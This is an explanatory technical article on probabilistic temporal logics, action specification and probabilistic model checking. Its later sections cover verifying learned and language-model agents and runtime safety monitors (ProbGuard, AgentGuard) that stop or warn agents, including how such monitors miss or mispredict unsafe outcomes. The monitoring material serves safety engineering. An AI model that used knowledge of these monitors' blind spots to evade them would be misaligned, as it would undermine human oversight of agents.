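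|---|---|---|---|
| Nested one-step bounds | no | no | yes, PSPACE-complete |
| Nested one-step bounds, imposed on every reachable state | yes | no | yes |
| Qualitative PCTL | yes | no | yes, in exponential time |
| PCTL limited to a fixed number of steps | no | yes | yes |
| Full PCTL | yes | yes | no |

When the formulas contain only one-step bounds, a program can list the finitely many truth assignments to a formula's parts. It deletes an assignment if no probability distribution over the assignments still on the list satisfies its bounds, and repeats this until it can delete no more. Each test checks whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution, and the assignments that remain form a finite model. This works because a one-step bound depends only on which formulas the next states satisfy.

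The probability that p holds two steps from now is the average of the next states' chances of leading to p, so the exact values of those chances matter, and infinitely many values are possible. If formulas look only a fixed number of steps ahead, these values matter for only that many steps. But a requirement that must hold forever can link each state's values to those of the states after it without end. In the 2024 proof, Chodil and Kučera needed only formulas of the form φ₁ ∧ P(G φ₂) = 1, where φ₁ and φ₂ look at most two steps ahead.

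SDL's general laws also hold in every state and can contain exact probabilities. They don't cause the same problem, because SDL identifies states with assignments of truth values, so n propositions give at most 2ⁿ states.

### How a formula can run a computer

The undecidability proofs translate a counter machine into a PCTL formula. A counter machine is a simple computer with two whole-number counters and a list of instructions that test whether a counter is zero and add or subtract 1. Such machines can carry out any computation.

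In the 2025 proof, a state represents the value of a counter by the probabilities v and w of two temporal properties. Adding 1 to the counter changes the pair (v, w) to

(λ / (1 − v), λw / (1 − v)),

where λ is a fixed number. Chodil and Kučera suggest the pair (1/12, 1/15) for zero. They print λ = 14/255, but their other numbers require 14/225, which gives these values:

| Counter | v | w |
|---|---|---|
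| 0 | 0.08333 | 0.06667 |
| 1 | 0.06788 | 0.00453 |
| 2 | 0.06675 | 0.00030 |

As the counter grows, v approaches 1/15 and w approaches 0, but neither reaches its limit, so every whole number can have its own pair of values. The formula is still finite because it only fixes the pair for zero and requires each later pair to fit the one before it.

A single probability would not be enough, because formulas about earlier states depend only on averages. One could replace a state with probability 0.068 by two equally likely states with probabilities 0.067 and 0.069, and the earlier formulas would keep their truth values. The counter would then have a wrong value, or none. Chodil and Kučera therefore choose pairs that lie at the corners of a convex region, and use the formula to keep all the relevant pairs inside it. A corner is never an average of other points in the region, so any replacement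 states must have the same pair as the original.

The formula in the 2024 proof always has a model, and it has a finite one exactly when the machine passes through only finitely many configurations. The 2025 formula has a model exactly when a machine that may choose between instructions can return to a marked instruction infinitely often. This second question is harder than the first, since even a program that could look up whether any other program halts could not always answer it.

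A program can confirm that a formula has a finite model whenever one exists. Kučera (2026), in *Finite PCTL Satisfiability*, explains that for any given n, whether the formula has a model with at most n states is a question about real arithmetic, which is decidable. A designer willing to limit the agent to n states can therefore always get an answer in principle. Without a limit, the program can try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it will search forever if there is no finite model. A computable upper limit on the size of the smallest finite model would show when to stop. Because finite satisfiability is undecidable, no such limit exists, however fast it grows with the length of the formula.

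The same reasoning rules out a complete proof system whose proofs a program can check for the formulas true in all finite models. With such a system, a program could search for a finite model of a formula φ and a proof of ¬φ at the same time, and one search would always succeed. The 2025 result also rules out such a system for the formulas true in all models, finite or infinite. It leaves open whether rules with infinitely many premises, like the Limit rule, could give PCTL a complete system, but a program could not check proofs in that system.

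## Writing a specification of what actions do

A program that tests entailment needs a description of the agent's actions, and listing every transition probability soon becomes impractical. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, give the example of ten light bulbs, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A table for flipping one switch would need over a million entries, one for each pair of states, although the action changes only one bulb. Modellers therefore write axioms, formulas that hold in every state and imply the table's entries.

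### Effect axioms

An effect axiom consists of a condition and the probabilities of an action's outcomes wherever that condition is true. This is one of the axioms that Rens and colleagues wrote for the oil-can robot in SLAP, whose formulas give exact probabilities:

*full* ∧ ¬*holding* → [grab]0.7 (*full* ∧ *holding*) ∧ [grab]0.3 ¬*holding*

They call a set of effect axioms for an action proper if it meets four conditions:

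- No outcome has probability 0.
- The probabilities in each axiom add up to 1.
- No two outcomes in the same axiom can be true together.
- No two axioms for the action have conditions that can be true together.

The last condition prevents an error that is easy to miss. Suppose a modeller writes one axiom that gives grabbing a full can a 0.7 probability of success, and another that gives grabbing a can on a greasy floor a 0.4 probability. Grabbing a full can on a greasy floor would then need both probabilities at once, so no model can contain a state where a full can stands on a greasy floor. The axioms therefore entail that this never happens, which the modeller didn't mean to claim. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe Herzig and Varzinczak's general principle that effect axioms should not entail new facts about which states are possible.

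### When an action is possible

An effect axiom implies that the action is executable where its condition is true, but does not determine whether it is executable elsewhere. A modeller can specify this with ψ → [α]1 ⊤, which makes α executable wherever ψ is true, and ψ → [α]0 ⊤, which makes it impossible there. To avoid writing these out, Rens and colleagues propose assuming that an action is executable only under the conditions that its other axioms mention. The robot can then weigh the can or put it back only when holding it.

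Under this rule, if a specification leaves out a case by mistake, the action becomes impossible in that case. None of the published axioms for drink covers a robot that is holding a full can and has drunk oil before. The robot can therefore never drink a second can of oil, although nothing in the story requires this restriction.

No list of conditions can include everything that might stop a grab from working, such as a power cut or a can glued to the floor. Researchers call this the qualification problem. Probabilities help because the 0.3 chance of failure can cover causes that the modeller hasn't listed. But a cause that persists from one attempt to the next needs its own proposition. *Action Networks* (2013) describes a model in which turning a key starts an engine with probability 0.9. After any number of failures, the next attempt still has a 0.9 chance in the model, although any driver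 would expect the car not to start. If a model of the robot left out the glue, it would likewise overestimate the chance that a retry works.

### What an action leaves alone

Putting the can back on the floor doesn't change how much oil is in it. This doesn't follow from an effect axiom whose only outcome is ¬*holding*, so the modeller needs frame axioms such as

*holding* ∧ *full* → [replace]1 *full*.

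This action has three more, one for an empty can and two for *drank*. The frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969, is how to avoid writing out everything that each action does not change.

Rens and colleagues use invariance statements. Inv(replace, *holding*, {*full*, *drank*}) means that if the robot puts the can back while holding it, *full* and *drank* keep their truth values. This statement takes the place of all four frame axioms. Weighing the can affects only what the robot knows, so a single invariance statement fully specifies that action.

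Without invariance statements, the published example has 15 effect axioms, because each one has to describe the state before and after the action in nearly full detail. With them, it has 4 effect axioms and 7 invariance statements. That is about a quarter fewer formulas, though Rens and colleagues describe it as about half as many. The saving grows quickly with the number of propositions. Adding *lit*, for whether the light is on, would turn the 15 axioms into 30, because each would need a version for a lit room and one for a dark room. The shorter specification would still have 11 formulas, with *lit* added to the list in each invariance statement.

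For deterministic actions, Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution needs only one axiom per proposition, which covers every action. For example, the robot is holding the can after an action if and only if the action was a clean catch, or the robot was already holding the can and the action was not replace. Bacchus and colleagues could use this solution because they split noisy actions into deterministic ones. In SLAP, a noisy action is a single action, and the language also cannot express "any action other than replace".

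### Filling the gaps

The effect axiom for grabbing a full can doesn't determine whether a can that the robot fails to grab is still full. Let m be the probability that a grab leaves the can full and on the floor. The earlier plan with one retry then gets the robot its oil with probability

0.7 × 0.85 × (1 + m) = 0.595 × (1 + m).

Rens and colleagues study two default assumptions, no change and uniformity. For very changeable environments, they also mention a third assumption that anything the axioms leave open always changes.

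| Assumption about a can that the robot fails to grab | m | Chance of drinking |
|---|---|---|
| It stays full (no change) | 0.3 | 0.7735 |
| It is equally likely to be full or empty (uniformity) | 0.15 | 0.684 |
| It is always empty (change) | 0 | 0.595 |
| The probabilities in our example | 0.2 | 0.714 |

If the robot must get the oil with probability at least 0.7, the plan meets this requirement under the first assumption and with the example's own numbers, but not under the next two assumptions. The 2013 paper's diagram of the grab action also divides the 0.3 into 0.2 and 0.1, so none of these defaults, combined with the axioms, gives the diagram's probabilities.

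Each of the two main defaults gives a bad answer in the example. Under the no-change default, where nothing changes unless an axiom requires it, a failed grab never spills any oil. When the robot drinks from an empty can, the axiom doesn't determine whether *drank* becomes true, so uniformity gives the robot a 0.5 chance of getting oil. The no-change default correctly gives 0. Rens and colleagues see no clear way to choose between the defaults without knowing the domain, and suggest that a combination may work better. Here, a modeller could assume no change for *drank* and uniformity for *full*.

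Assuming as little change as possible over a whole story can leave its ending open. In the Yale shooting problem, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe, someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots at a living person. If the person dies, the story has one departure from the rule that things stay as they are. It also has one if the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait and the person survives, so minimising change gives no reason to prefer the first ending. Rens and colleagues avoid this problem by applying their default to each action separately, so waiting leaves the gun loaded.

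Another weakness of uniformity is that its results depend on the choice of propositions. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives the example of an object about which nothing is known. If the only proposition is *colourful*, it gets probability 1/2. If the language instead has the propositions *red*, *blue* and *green*, and "colourful" means that at least one of them is true, the probability is 7/8, because seven of the eight combinations of truth values make the object colourful.

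The same thing can happen with the oil can. Suppose the modeller replaces *full* with two propositions, *upright* and *intact*, and the can is full exactly when both are true. A failed grab then has four possible results with probability 0.3/4 = 0.075 each, and the can is full in only one of them. The chance of drinking falls from 0.684 to 0.640, although nothing about the robot has changed. The no-change default gives 0.7735 with either choice of propositions, since a can that stays upright and intact stays full.

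Adding an unrelated proposition such as *lit* would not affect the result. *Measure Selection* (2013) makes the same distinction for maximum entropy, the principle of choosing the most evenly spread distribution that fits the known facts. *A Stochastic Belief Management Architecture for Agent Control*, by Rens, Meyer and Moodley, nevertheless uses this principle to fill in missing transition probabilities, so that an agent can still function when its model is incomplete. In their example, an action has four possible next states, and the modeller has specified probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 for two of them. The principle assigns 0.15 to each of the other two.

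### Reasoning from every model that fits

A modeller can also leave m unspecified. The axiom then has a model for every m from 0 to 0.3, and a conclusion follows only if it is true in all of them. We can conclude only that the plan with one retry works with probability between 0.595 and 0.7735. The lower limit is the same as for a plan without a retry, because in the worst case every failed grab empties the can.

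These limits don't settle whether the plan meets the requirement of 0.7. By the formula, it does exactly when m is at least 0.7/0.595 − 1, or about 0.176, so an engineer would have to find out whether m is that large. If trials showed that at least 6 in 10 failed grabs leave the can full, m would be at least 0.18. The modeller could add this bound as an axiom, and the requirement would then follow.

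Halpern and Koller proved that any method of probabilistic inference is essentially entailment if it ignores irrelevant information and its results don't depend on the choice of propositions. They also point out that entailment is weak. If at least 90% of birds fly, nothing useful follows about red birds, since the red ones might all be among those that don't fly. This weakness matters less for effect axioms, because they apply to every state where their condition is true, not just on average. For example, if grabbing a full can succeeds with probability 0.7, so does grabbing a full red can.

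Eiter and Lukasiewicz's language also leaves such gaps open, and they criticise an earlier action language for assuming that the unspecified possibilities are equally likely. In one of their examples, a robot must go to a place with two objects, pick one up and carry it to a third place. The two moves succeed with probabilities 0.95 and 0.9, and the robot may pick up either object. It delivers an object with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The guaranteed probability of delivering a particular object is 0, because the robot might always pick up the other one. Assuming that both choices are equally likely would give 0.4275, which nothing in the description supports. A second trip raises the guaranteed probability to 0.855², or about 0.731, because the robot has only one object left to pick up.

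### A fault in a published axiom

Meeting the four conditions doesn't make an axiom true. In their 2015 paper on SDL, Rens and colleagues give this effect axiom for grab:

¬*holding* ⇒ [grab](*full* ∧ *holding*) = 0.8 ∧ [grab](¬*full* ∧ *holding*) = 0.1 ∧ [grab](¬*full* ∧ ¬*holding*) = 0.1

The probabilities add up to 1, the outcomes exclude each other, and no other effect axiom for grab overlaps with this one. But *full* doesn't appear in the condition, so the axiom also applies to an empty can and implies that grabbing one fills it with probability 0.8.

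A query can expose the fault. SDL doesn't allow general laws in queries, so the modeller has to ask about the robot's beliefs:

B(¬*full* ∧ ¬*holding*) = 1 → ⟦grab+nil⟧ B *full* = 0.8

This formula follows from the published axioms. It means that if a robot is certain the can is empty and not in its gripper, then after a grab and an uninformative observation it becomes 80% sure that the can is full.

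To correct the fault, one can restrict the published axiom to full cans and add an axiom for empty ones, with the probabilities from the 2013 paper:

- *full* ∧ ¬*holding* ⇒ [grab](*full* ∧ *holding*) = 0.8 ∧ [grab](¬*full* ∧ *holding*) = 0.1 ∧ [grab](¬*full* ∧ ¬*holding*) = 0.1
- ¬*full* ∧ ¬*holding* ⇒ [grab](¬*full* ∧ *holding*) = 0.9 ∧ [grab](¬*full* ∧ ¬*holding*) = 0.1

The robot's belief that the can is full is then 0 after the grab, as it should be.

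The published query about reading "medium" does not reveal the fault, because it remains true when the axioms are corrected. With the same initial beliefs, the correction slightly raises the robot's belief after this reading that it is holding the can, from 0.851 to 0.862, but lowers its belief that the can is full from 0.72 to 0.52. How the initial 0.7 for a full can divides between "held" and "not held" also matters under the corrected axioms, whereas it made no difference under the faulty axiom.

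Another published answer, that drinking twice after the grab has utility at most 7, is false under the corrected axioms. Holding an empty can earns a reward of 10. The faulty axiom gives this state a probability of 0.1 after the grab, but the corrected axioms give it at least 0.2, no matter how the initial 0.7 is divided. This increase adds at least 1 to the utility, raising it from 6.925 to at least 7.925.

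The 2015 paper leaves the frame problem aside, but a single frame axiom would have revealed the mistake. The law ¬*full* ∧ ¬*holding* ⇒ [grab]¬*full* = 1 means that an empty can outside the gripper stays empty when grabbed. No model satisfies both this law and the published axiom, because they contradict each other in any state with an empty can outside the gripper, and every SDL model includes such a state. With the law added, the decision procedure would have found the specification inconsistent.

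## Checking an agent against a probabilistic specification

Once a modeller has fixed every probability, the specification has a single model. A program can then compute whether a requirement is true in that model, instead of searching every model that fits the description. This is called model checking, and the requirements are often PCTL formulas. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys about 25 years of work on model checking for systems with random behaviour.

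### What PCTL formulas can require

The formula P(F *drank*) ≥ 0.75 requires the runs on which F *drank* is true to have a total probability of at least 0.75. PCTL has the same temporal operators as PATL: X for the next state, U for "until", F for "eventually" and G for "always". U and F can have a step limit. The table gives values for an oil-can robot that grabs whenever the full can is on the floor, drinks when it is holding the can, and otherwise waits.

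| Path formula | Meaning | Probability from the floor |
|---|---|---|
| X *holding* | the robot is holding the can after one step | 0.7 |
| F≤3 *drank* | it drinks within three steps | 0.714 |
| F *drank* | it drinks at some point | 0.74375 |
| G(*full* ∨ *drank*) | it never wastes the oil | 0.74375 |
| *full* U *holding* | the can stays full until the robot holds it | 0.875 |

The until operator can exclude runs that reach the goal in the wrong way. In the version by Rens and colleagues, the robot can also pick up an empty can, with probability 0.9 per attempt. If it keeps trying, it eventually holds the can with probability 1, so P(F *holding*) = 1. But P(*full* U *holding*) is still 0.875, because this formula excludes the runs where the robot knocks the can over first.

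### Computing the best chance of success

In an MDP, the probability of a path formula also depends on the policy. A model checker therefore computes the largest and smallest probabilities over all policies, which Makarova and Abbas write as Pmax and Pmin. To find Pmax(φ U ψ), it goes through these steps:

1. Find the states where φ and ψ are true, starting with the innermost formulas if there are bounds inside bounds.
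2. Give the value 1 to every state where ψ is true, and 0 to every state from which no run satisfies φ U ψ.
3. For every other state s, write down the equation x(s) = the largest value, over the actions a that are executable in s, of the sum over all t of T(s, a, t) × x(t).
4. Find the smallest solution of these equations.

For Pmin, the equations use the smallest value over the actions instead of the largest.

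For F *drank*, short for ⊤ U *drank*, the drank state has value 1 and the held state has value 0.85. In the floor state the robot can grab or wait, so its value x is the larger of 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.2x and x itself. Solving x = 0.595 + 0.2x gives x = 0.74375. Because waiting leaves x unchanged, every larger number up to 1 also solves the full equation. The correct value is again the smallest solution, 0.74375.

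The requirement P(F *drank*) ≥ 0.75 therefore fails narrowly under every policy, and the designer has to improve the robot or relax the requirement. The robot gets hold of the can with probability 0.875, so raising the success rate of drinking from 0.85 to 0.858 would be enough. The bound has to come from outside the logic. According to Makarova and Abbas, engineers often derive such bounds from component failure rates and a broader argument about what is acceptable.

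Programs often solve large systems of equations by iteration. The program starts with 1 at the drank state and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly replaces each x(s) with the value of the right-hand side of its equation. The floor state's value is 0.595 after the second round, then 0.714, 0.7378, 0.7426 and so on. The value after k rounds is the best chance of drinking within k steps, so the same calculation also handles step limits.

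Stopping the computation too early can give a badly wrong answer. A gripper that has a one-in-a-million chance of grasping the can on each attempt, and otherwise misses harmlessly, will eventually grasp it with probability 1. But each round of the computation raises the value by at most 0.000001, so a program that stops when the changes fall below 0.00001 would report a probability near 0. Safer methods compute an upper bound as well as this lower one, and stop when the two are close.

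Another method is to find the smallest numbers that satisfy x(s) ≥ the sum for every action. This is a linear programming problem, which takes polynomial time to solve. Konur (2010), in *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics*, reports that the first bound on model checking for TPCTL, an early probabilistic temporal logic with deadlines, was exponential time, and that a later proof reduced it to polynomial time.

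PRISM and Storm are two widely used model checkers. Both can read models in the PRISM language, where a single line describes each action in a given kind of state. If we number the floor, held and knocked-over states 0, 1 and 2, the line for grab is:

`[grab] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.2:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=2);`

### When the verdict depends on one number

The 0.1 chance of knocking the can over was an assumption. Suppose we know only that this chance, k, lies between 0.05 and 0.15, while the chance of getting hold of the can is still 0.7. The chance of a harmless miss is then 0.3 − k, and the best chance of drinking is

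0.595 / (0.7 + k).

This is about 0.793 for k = 0.05 and exactly 0.70 for k = 0.15. The requirement of 0.75 holds only if k is at most about 0.093, so the verdict depends on a number that nobody has measured precisely. Even 1,000 recorded grabs might not be enough to decide. If the robot knocked the can over in 100 of them, a 95% confidence interval for k would run from roughly 0.08 to 0.12. The result would then be between about 0.726 and 0.763, and the requirement could either hold or fail.

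Interval models represent this uncertainty by giving each transition a range of probabilities. The model checker solves the equations twice, once with the least favourable values in each range and once with the most favourable, and reports both answers. If the lower answer meets the requirement, the requirement holds for every choice of probabilities within the ranges.

The computed ranges can be too wide when one unknown affects several probabilities. Suppose a tighter grip makes grabbing more reliable but squeezes oil out of the can, so that grabbing succeeds with probability 0.7 + d and drinking with probability 0.85 − d, where d lies between −0.05 and 0.05. A robot that grabs once and then drinks succeeds with probability between 0.585 and 0.6. An interval model lets the two probabilities vary independently, so its range runs from 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 to 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

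Statistical model checking replaces the equations with simulation. It runs the model many times under a fixed policy and counts how often the path formula is true. To estimate a probability to within ε, with at most a probability δ of a larger error, it is enough to make

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. This number doesn't depend on how many states the model has, which makes the method attractive for very large models. But close calls are expensive. Distinguishing 0.74375 from 0.75 with 95% confidence takes about 47,000 runs by this formula. Simulation also needs a policy to simulate, so it can't by itself establish what holds under every policy. And it doesn't help with a wrong value of k, because the simulated robot knocks the can over exactly as often as the model specifies.

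### A rocket whose verdicts change with the time step

Kurpiewski and colleagues checked models of the Perun, a rocket designed to carry experiments to an altitude of 150 km. A state consists of the time, velocity, position and attitude, and the rocket can keep its engine running or disengage it. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting transitions in recorded test flights and in simulated flights with random weather. A state is "good" if it is close enough to the ideal flight at that moment, and the limit is equivalent to a deviation of perhaps 500 metres.

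One requirement was that the rocket has a strategy for finishing its flight in a good state with probability at least p. Another was that, with probability at least p, the rocket is in a good state whenever its engine is disengaged. These are the verdicts for p = 0.5 when the rocket can observe its exact state:

| Time step | States | Finishes in a good state | Good whenever disengaged |
|---|---|---|---|
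| 1.0 s | 1,102 | true | true |
| 0.5 s | 2,209 | false | false |
| 0.2 s | 5,602 | false | true |
| 0.1 s | 11,210 | no answer within 4 hours | false |

The last column alternates between true and false as the time step shrinks. Every row describes the same rocket, so at least two of the verdicts must be wrong about it. A designer who tried only the 1.0-second model would have got two reassuring answers.

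For p = 0.9, both requirements failed wherever the checker gave an answer, although both were true at every time step in a model without probabilities. If "true" in that model meant that the rocket could succeed whatever the weather did, its probability of success would be 1 in a probabilistic model with the same transitions. The model without probabilities therefore seems to let the rocket choose among outcomes that depend on chance.

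### Checking policies that an agent has learned

A learned policy may be a neural network with too many weights to analyse one by one. COOL-MC, a tool built around Storm, treats the network as a black box. It starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action, and adds to its model only the states to which that action can lead. It then does the same for each new state. The result is a Markov chain, and Storm computes the probability that the PCTL path formula holds in it.

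*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to a benchmark derived from about 17,000 patient records. The model has 717 states and 25 actions, each combining one of five doses of fluids with one of five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Across all policies, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751. The learned policy achieved the maximum, which isn't surprising because its training began by imitating an optimal policy, and a shield replaced any suboptimal action during further training.

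In 93.4% of states, the most important input to the policy was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross warns that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and could fail outside the model. No one could have detected this from the survival probability, because it was already as high as the model allows.

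A minimum probability can also be misleading, because the policy that attains it may be a bad one. Gross finds that the probability of dying without ever reaching severe organ failure is at least 0.0504, and describes this as the result under even the most favourable policy. But a policy can lower this probability by letting patients develop severe organ failure before they die.

Language models can also act as policies. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turned each state into a prompt and read an action from the answer. The open models they tested generally did worse than policies trained with deep reinforcement learning. The method requires a model to give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, so they fixed the random seeds. Storm's result therefore applies to one combination of language model, seed,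 prompt and answer parser.

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), language models write the weights of a small network that serves as the policy. In 18 runs on three tasks, every network achieved the highest probability of success that any policy could. In one task, a taxi has to complete two jobs and refuel on the way. A further requirement, written with the until operator, is that until both jobs are done, the taxi must never carry a passenger while it has less than 4 units of fuel.

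One network satisfied this fuel requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. A language model then edited the weights to correct the other states. The new network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but satisfied the requirement with probability 0. The two measures can differ this much because mistakes affect the probability only in states the taxi can reach, and a single mistake in a state it always passes through can make every run fail. After the language model received Storm's result, one more edit restored the probability to 1.

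### Learning a model from an agent's traces

These studies start from a given model of the environment. For a language-model agent working in a house or on a code base, there may be no such model, but one can estimate the probabilities from records of what the agent does. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Pro2Guard*) does this using a few true-or-false propositions. For a household robot, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of truth values is a state of a Markov chain.

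Raw frequencies give probability 0 to any outcome missing from the records. Suppose 30 recorded grabs by the oil-can robot include 21 catches, 9 misses and no knocks. Even if the true chance of a knock is 0.1, there is about a 4% chance of seeing none in 30 grabs. Wang and colleagues add 1 to the count for every transition the designer considers possible. The estimates become 22/33, 10/33 and 1/33, so the model still allows for a knock.

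While the agent is working, a monitor looks up the probability, from the current state, that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. In tests with a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| Monitor | Unsafe | Tasks completed | Unsafe outcomes per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0.68 |
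| Stops the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.52 |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 0.25 |
| Warns the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.29 |

Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevents most unsafe outcomes, largely because it also prevents the agent from doing most of its work. A warning lets the agent finish more than four times as many tasks and is only slightly less safe per completed task.

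Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated self-driving car. At θ = 0.3 it gave no false alarms, but in one scenario it predicted a collision only 0.34 seconds ahead. At θ = 0.7 it warned 23.87 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe run. These alarms don't prove that the estimates were wrong. If each drive has a 0.6 chance of staying safe, about six in ten will be safe, but a monitor with θ = 0.7 will flag those too.

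*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) keeps updating its model of an agent while the agent runs. Its proof of concept observes an agent that repairs software, treats the agent's tool calls as actions in an MDP, and passes the MDP to Storm. Koohestani proposes using the maximum probability of success to predict how likely a repair is, but this is the chance of a repair if the agent always called the best tool. An agent that searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar calls 25% of the time, as in Koohestani's example, may do much worse. Predicting what the agent will do requires including these frequencies in the model, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain.

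### From a verified model to a safe agent

A positive verdict establishes that a policy, or every policy, satisfies a formula in a particular model. To conclude that an agent is safe, one needs further premises:

- The model matches the real system.
- The propositions and the formula capture what matters.
- The state space is small enough to check without leaving out anything important.
- The agent doesn't change after the check.

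Because its probabilities are estimated, a model may not match the system. The records behind the sepsis model date from 2001 to 2012, and treatment has changed since. One way to address this is to use intervals for the probabilities. Another is to use learning theory to calculate how many traces guarantee a given accuracy. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, Wang and colleagues would have needed between 185 and 1,016 traces for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks. They used 30 per scenario or task, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the evidence that their monitor is useful comes from the test results.

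Combining correct probabilities can also give a wrong result if correlations are ignored. Suppose an agent leaks private data only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 1 case in 10. If they miss cases independently, the chance of a leak is 0.01, but if they always miss the same cases, it is 0.1. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) compute upper bounds on the chance that an agent violates a security policy that hold whatever the correlations.

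None of these methods repairs a model whose states leave out something relevant, such as how often the robot has already failed. More traces only give a more precise estimate of the wrong model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers estimation errors but not a poor choice of states. A modeller can add the missing history to the states only if they know what is missing.

A true formula can guarantee less than it seems to, depending on how its propositions are defined. Another requirement in the rocket study is that the flight ends in a good state or with the engine disengaged. With exact observations, the rocket could ensure this with probability at least 0.9 at every time step. But a rocket that has shut down its engine meets the requirement wherever it comes down, and a "good" state is defined by the planned trajectory, not by the distance from prohibited areas.

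Checking more requirements and varying the task can help when a specification is incomplete. Gross took six networks that completed two taxi jobs with probability 1 and checked them on three jobs. Four networks completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two completed it with probability 0. Checking the original formula could not have revealed this difference, because the formula is already true once the second job is done. Varying the task this way exposes some omissions, but a person still has to think of the variation.

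The model's size is a more technical obstacle, because each new proposition can double the number of states. Checking a single policy helps, since the program can ignore actions the policy never takes. For the sepsis policy, this reduced the transitions from 112,821 to 35,045 but didn't remove any states. It also helps to merge bisimilar states, or to start with a coarse model that includes all the behaviour of the detailed one. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) describes how to refine the coarse model automatically whenever it produces a violation that the detailed model doesn't have.

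These replies are only partly adequate for language-model agents. COOL-MC requires the policy to depend only on the current state, so if an agent uses its whole conversation, the state would have to include that conversation. Describing the state with a few propositions keeps the model small, but again raises the question of whether they capture enough.

Koohestani points out that a proof made before deployment may no longer hold once an agent adapts to its experience. This objection doesn't apply to a fixed network in a fixed environment, where anyone can reproduce the verdict. For other agents, the best response is to keep monitoring the agent and updating the model, as AgentGuard does. ProbGuard doesn't update its chain during use, even though its warnings change the behaviour the chain describes. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) concludes that systems that adapt in use need monitoring,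 but that monitoring can't replace evidence from requirements, simulation and audits.

### What testing alone can establish

Testing the real agent doesn't require a model of it. If a can is glued to the floor, a test will show that the grab fails, even if nobody anticipated the glue. Testers must still decide what counts as failure, and the results carry over only if the test conditions resemble those in which the agent will be used.

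Testing is weakest for rare failures. If 300 independent runs produce no failure, one can be about 95% confident that the probability of failure is below 0.01. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, one needs about 3 million runs without a failure. A model checker can compute such a small probability in seconds, but the result is only as reliable as the numbers in the model.

Whether a test finds a failure also depends on what it tests. The taxi network that chose optimal actions in 98.4% of states would have done very well in a test of separate decisions, but a single complete run would have revealed its failure, because it violated the fuel requirement with certainty. No number of two-job runs would have revealed the failure of the networks that failed at the third job.

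Model checking can make testing more efficient by identifying which quantity to measure. For the oil-can robot, the equation shows that meeting the 0.75 requirement depends on whether a grab knocks the can over more than about 9.3% of the time. An engineer can therefore test the grab alone and stop once the trials show whether the rate is above or below that threshold.
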